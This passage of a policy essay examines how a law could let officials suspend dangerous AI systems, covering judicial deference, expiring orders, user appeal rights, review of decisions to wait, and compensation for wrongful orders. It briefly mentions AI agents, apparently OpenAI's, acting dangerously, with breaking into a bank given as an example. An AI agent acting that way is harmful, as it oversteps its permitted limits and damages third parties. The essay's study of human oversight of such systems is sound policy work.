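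Goitein (2025), in *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule*, points out that American presidents get their emergency powers mainly from Congress, not from the Constitution. Congress can therefore attach a stricter limit when it creates a new power, and it should do so then, because a president can veto any later attempt to add one. The only legislative check in H.R. 9917 is a report to Congress, which would inform legislators about an order they could rarely stop.

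### How far judges defer

A court can also be a weak check if it accepts whatever officials tell it about national security. Diamond finds that American judges often refuse to decide whether a declared emergency is real, treating it as a "political question". They are more willing to decide whether a statute allows the action. In February 2026, for example, the Supreme Court struck down tariffs that President Trump had imposed under an emergency law.

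Some judges have also examined the facts. A judge Trump appointed blocked his deployment of National Guard troops in Oregon after finding his reasons "simply untethered" to the facts. Five courts stopped the administration from halting offshore wind projects, although it had cited national security.

Judges have good reasons to give officials some deference. Officials have intelligence that judges cannot easily assess, and a judge who wrongly lifts an order may contribute to a disaster. Thayer, of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, accepts that a national security claim does not rule out judicial review. But in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026) he argues that Judge Lin, who ruled for Anthropic in August, gave too little weight to what the military needs from a supplier of essential AI.

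Courts should defer less to the government on a shutdown order than in the Pentagon case. The designation in that case was largely a decision about whose products the military buys, while a shutdown takes a product away from all its users. The harm would also extend beyond one company's finances, so the D.C. Circuit's reasoning on the stay would not apply directly. The government would argue that a dangerous model also threatens the public, and the court would still have to judge how likely that harm was.

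Drafters can influence how judges approach the question. Under Section 44709, the NTSB, at the full hearing, "is not bound by findings of fact" of the FAA. A shutdown law could give the court the same freedom from the official's findings. It could also direct the court to give weight to an official's forecast of harm only if the official has explained the method and disclosed the evidence against it. Judges would then decide questions within their competence, such as whether an agent had broken into a bank, but would still give officials some deference on what it might do next.

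### A sequence with a default ending

A law that avoids these failures could work in five steps. For a US law, the time limits match the graded standard of evidence suggested earlier:

1. **A short order.** The director of CISA can restrict part of a system for up to 72 hours, or suspend all of it for up to 24, without anyone's approval.
2. **Outside review.** A duty judge with technical advisers hears both sides before that time runs out.
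3. **Expiry.** The order ends unless the judge extends it, for no more than 14 days at a time.
4. **A right for users.** People and organisations that lose something important can challenge the order even if the company doesn't.
5. **A published review.** An independent reviewer reports on every order within 60 days of its end.

One to three days gives the director enough time to collect the first evidence without ruining most companies. A company that alleges a political motive should be able to reach the duty judge at once.

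The judge has to be available at weekends. Lutnick's letter arrived on a Friday evening. India's committees count working days, and the NTSB excludes weekends from its five days, so a review of that letter on either schedule might not have finished until well into the following week. A deadline counted in hours is harder to prolong. If the evidence is too complicated to assess in a day, the judge could allow one further period of 48 hours, with the narrowest order that still contains the danger.

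Officials will resist automatic expiry most, since a judge's mistake or a missed deadline could put a dangerous system back in use. Suppose officials suspend ten models in a year, three of them without justification, and each suspension costs $50 million a day. If a court takes 20 days to lift the three bad orders, they cost $3 billion. If they expire after one day, they cost $150 million, which saves $2.85 billion. Suppose also that the hurried judge wrongly ends one in ten of the seven justified orders, or 0.7 a year on average. Expiry is still worthwhile if each of those mistakes allows less than about $4.1 billion in harm. These figures are invented, and the calculation assumes that the judge catches every bad order. Expiry might not be worthwhile when a catastrophe is possible, so the government should be able to appeal immediately, and a higher court should be able to keep the order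 in force for a few days while it decides.

Officials could also avoid the time limit by letting one order lapse and issuing another, as in Manipur. The law should forbid a second order on the same facts without a judge's approval.

Users need their own right to appeal because the company may not want to. Only a customer, Legion, sued over the June order. H.R. 9917 mentions only the company, and courts could read that as barring appeals by anyone else. In *Block v. Community Nutrition Institute* (1984), the Supreme Court held that consumers could not challenge federal milk-price orders because Congress had provided a review process for milk dealers but not for consumers. Aviation law, by contrast, lets any "person adversely affected" by an FAA order appeal.

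A popular model has millions of users, and the duty judge could not handle separate lawsuits from even a few of them. The court could hear all users' claims in one case, limit it to those with a serious loss, such as an interrupted medical service, and appoint one lawyer to represent them. That lawyer would be especially useful if the company privately agreed to the order, because nobody else would argue against it before the judge. The US surveillance court has been able to appoint outside lawyers to argue the other side since 2015.

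A review after the order ends can examine questions that an urgent hearing has to skip, such as whether a gentler measure would have worked. Canada's Emergencies Act requires an inquiry after every emergency. The government used the Act for nine days in February 2022 against truckers' protests. A year later the inquiry's head, Justice Paul Rouleau, concluded with some reluctance that the government had met the legal threshold. In January 2024 a federal judge decided that it had not. The inquiry was still useful, because Rouleau and the judge both published their reasons and evidence for others to assess. The United States still has no published review of this kind for the June order.

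### Reviewing a failure to act

Every step so far restrains an official who gives an order. If nobody also reviews the decision to wait, doing nothing is usually the safest choice for the official's career.

American courts can rarely force an agency to act. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985) the Supreme Court held that courts should generally presume they cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce the law. In *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004) it added that a court can order an agency to act only when the law requires a specific action. A shutdown law could meet that condition by requiring the director to decide whether to act. If a developer, a government tester or a victim such as Hugging Face reported a serious danger, the director would have 24 hours to issue an order or record a reason for waiting. A court could enforce the deadline without telling the director what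 to decide.

Under H.R. 9917, a failure to respond counts as a refusal. Here, a report that gets no response should instead go automatically to a second official who can give the order. This rule would not have stopped OpenAI's agents before anyone knew whose they were. It might have forced the FAA to write down in December 2018 why it was leaving the 737 MAX in service despite its own crash estimate.

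The reviewer who reports on shutdown orders should also examine a random sample of decisions to wait, including those that no disaster followed, to see how often waiting was right. A reviewer who looks only at disasters will judge each decision to wait with hindsight, and officials will respond by ordering shutdowns to protect themselves.

### Paying for wrongful orders

Compensation could repay companies and users for a wrongful order and make officials more careful. It could also make them too careful.

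American law provides little compensation in similar cases. A private party that obtains a restraining order must normally provide security to cover the other side's losses if the order turns out to be wrongful, but Rule 65 exempts the federal government. Under the Equal Access to Justice Act, some people who defeat the government can recover their legal costs. In one such case, described in NTSB's *Order Granting Stay* (2025), a judge awarded Matt Burrows part of the fees he had claimed, and the FAA appealed four days later. The Act covers only individuals and organisations below certain size limits, so Legion might qualify but Anthropic is far too large. Nothing is awarded if the government's position was "substantially justified".

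The effect of full compensation depends on what the official already takes into account. In the earlier example, a full suspension that costs $350 million and would prevent $5 billion of harm has a threshold of 7 per cent. Suppose the official's department must repay the $350 million whenever the danger turns out not to be real, and the official counts that payment as a cost:

| Official | Threshold without compensation | Threshold with compensation |
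|---|---|---|
| Already counts the losses of the company and its users | 7% | About 13% |
| Ignores those losses | Just above zero | About 6.5% |

Compensation brings a careless official, who would otherwise ignore the loss a shutdown causes, close to the right threshold for acting. A careful official already weighs that loss, so compensation leads them to count it twice and wait until the probability of harm is nearly twice as high. Legislators cannot easily know in advance which kind of official will hold the power.

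Compensation should be due only when a court finds that an order lacked the required grounds, went clearly beyond them or had an improper purpose. The court should judge the order by what the official knew at the time. In the same example, only about 4.5 per cent of the alarm's warnings are real, so more than nine in ten orders based on a single warning would prove unnecessary, including narrow orders that were well worth giving. Paying compensation for every false alarm would punish officials for following the rule.

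If the money comes from a central government fund, the official's department loses nothing and has no financial reason to hesitate, but the payment does little to deter abuse. In that case, an official who acted for a political purpose should face personal consequences, such as dismissal or a ban on holding the power again, that do not apply to honest mistakes.

A central fund could pay affected users first, up to a fixed limit, because most of them had no part in the fault that led to the order and cannot absorb the loss as easily as a large developer can. The developer should receive less if it hid the fault or ignored a warning. Otherwise, a company could delay telling the government about a dangerous agent, then collect public money because the government, working from incomplete facts, ordered a broader shutdown than necessary.
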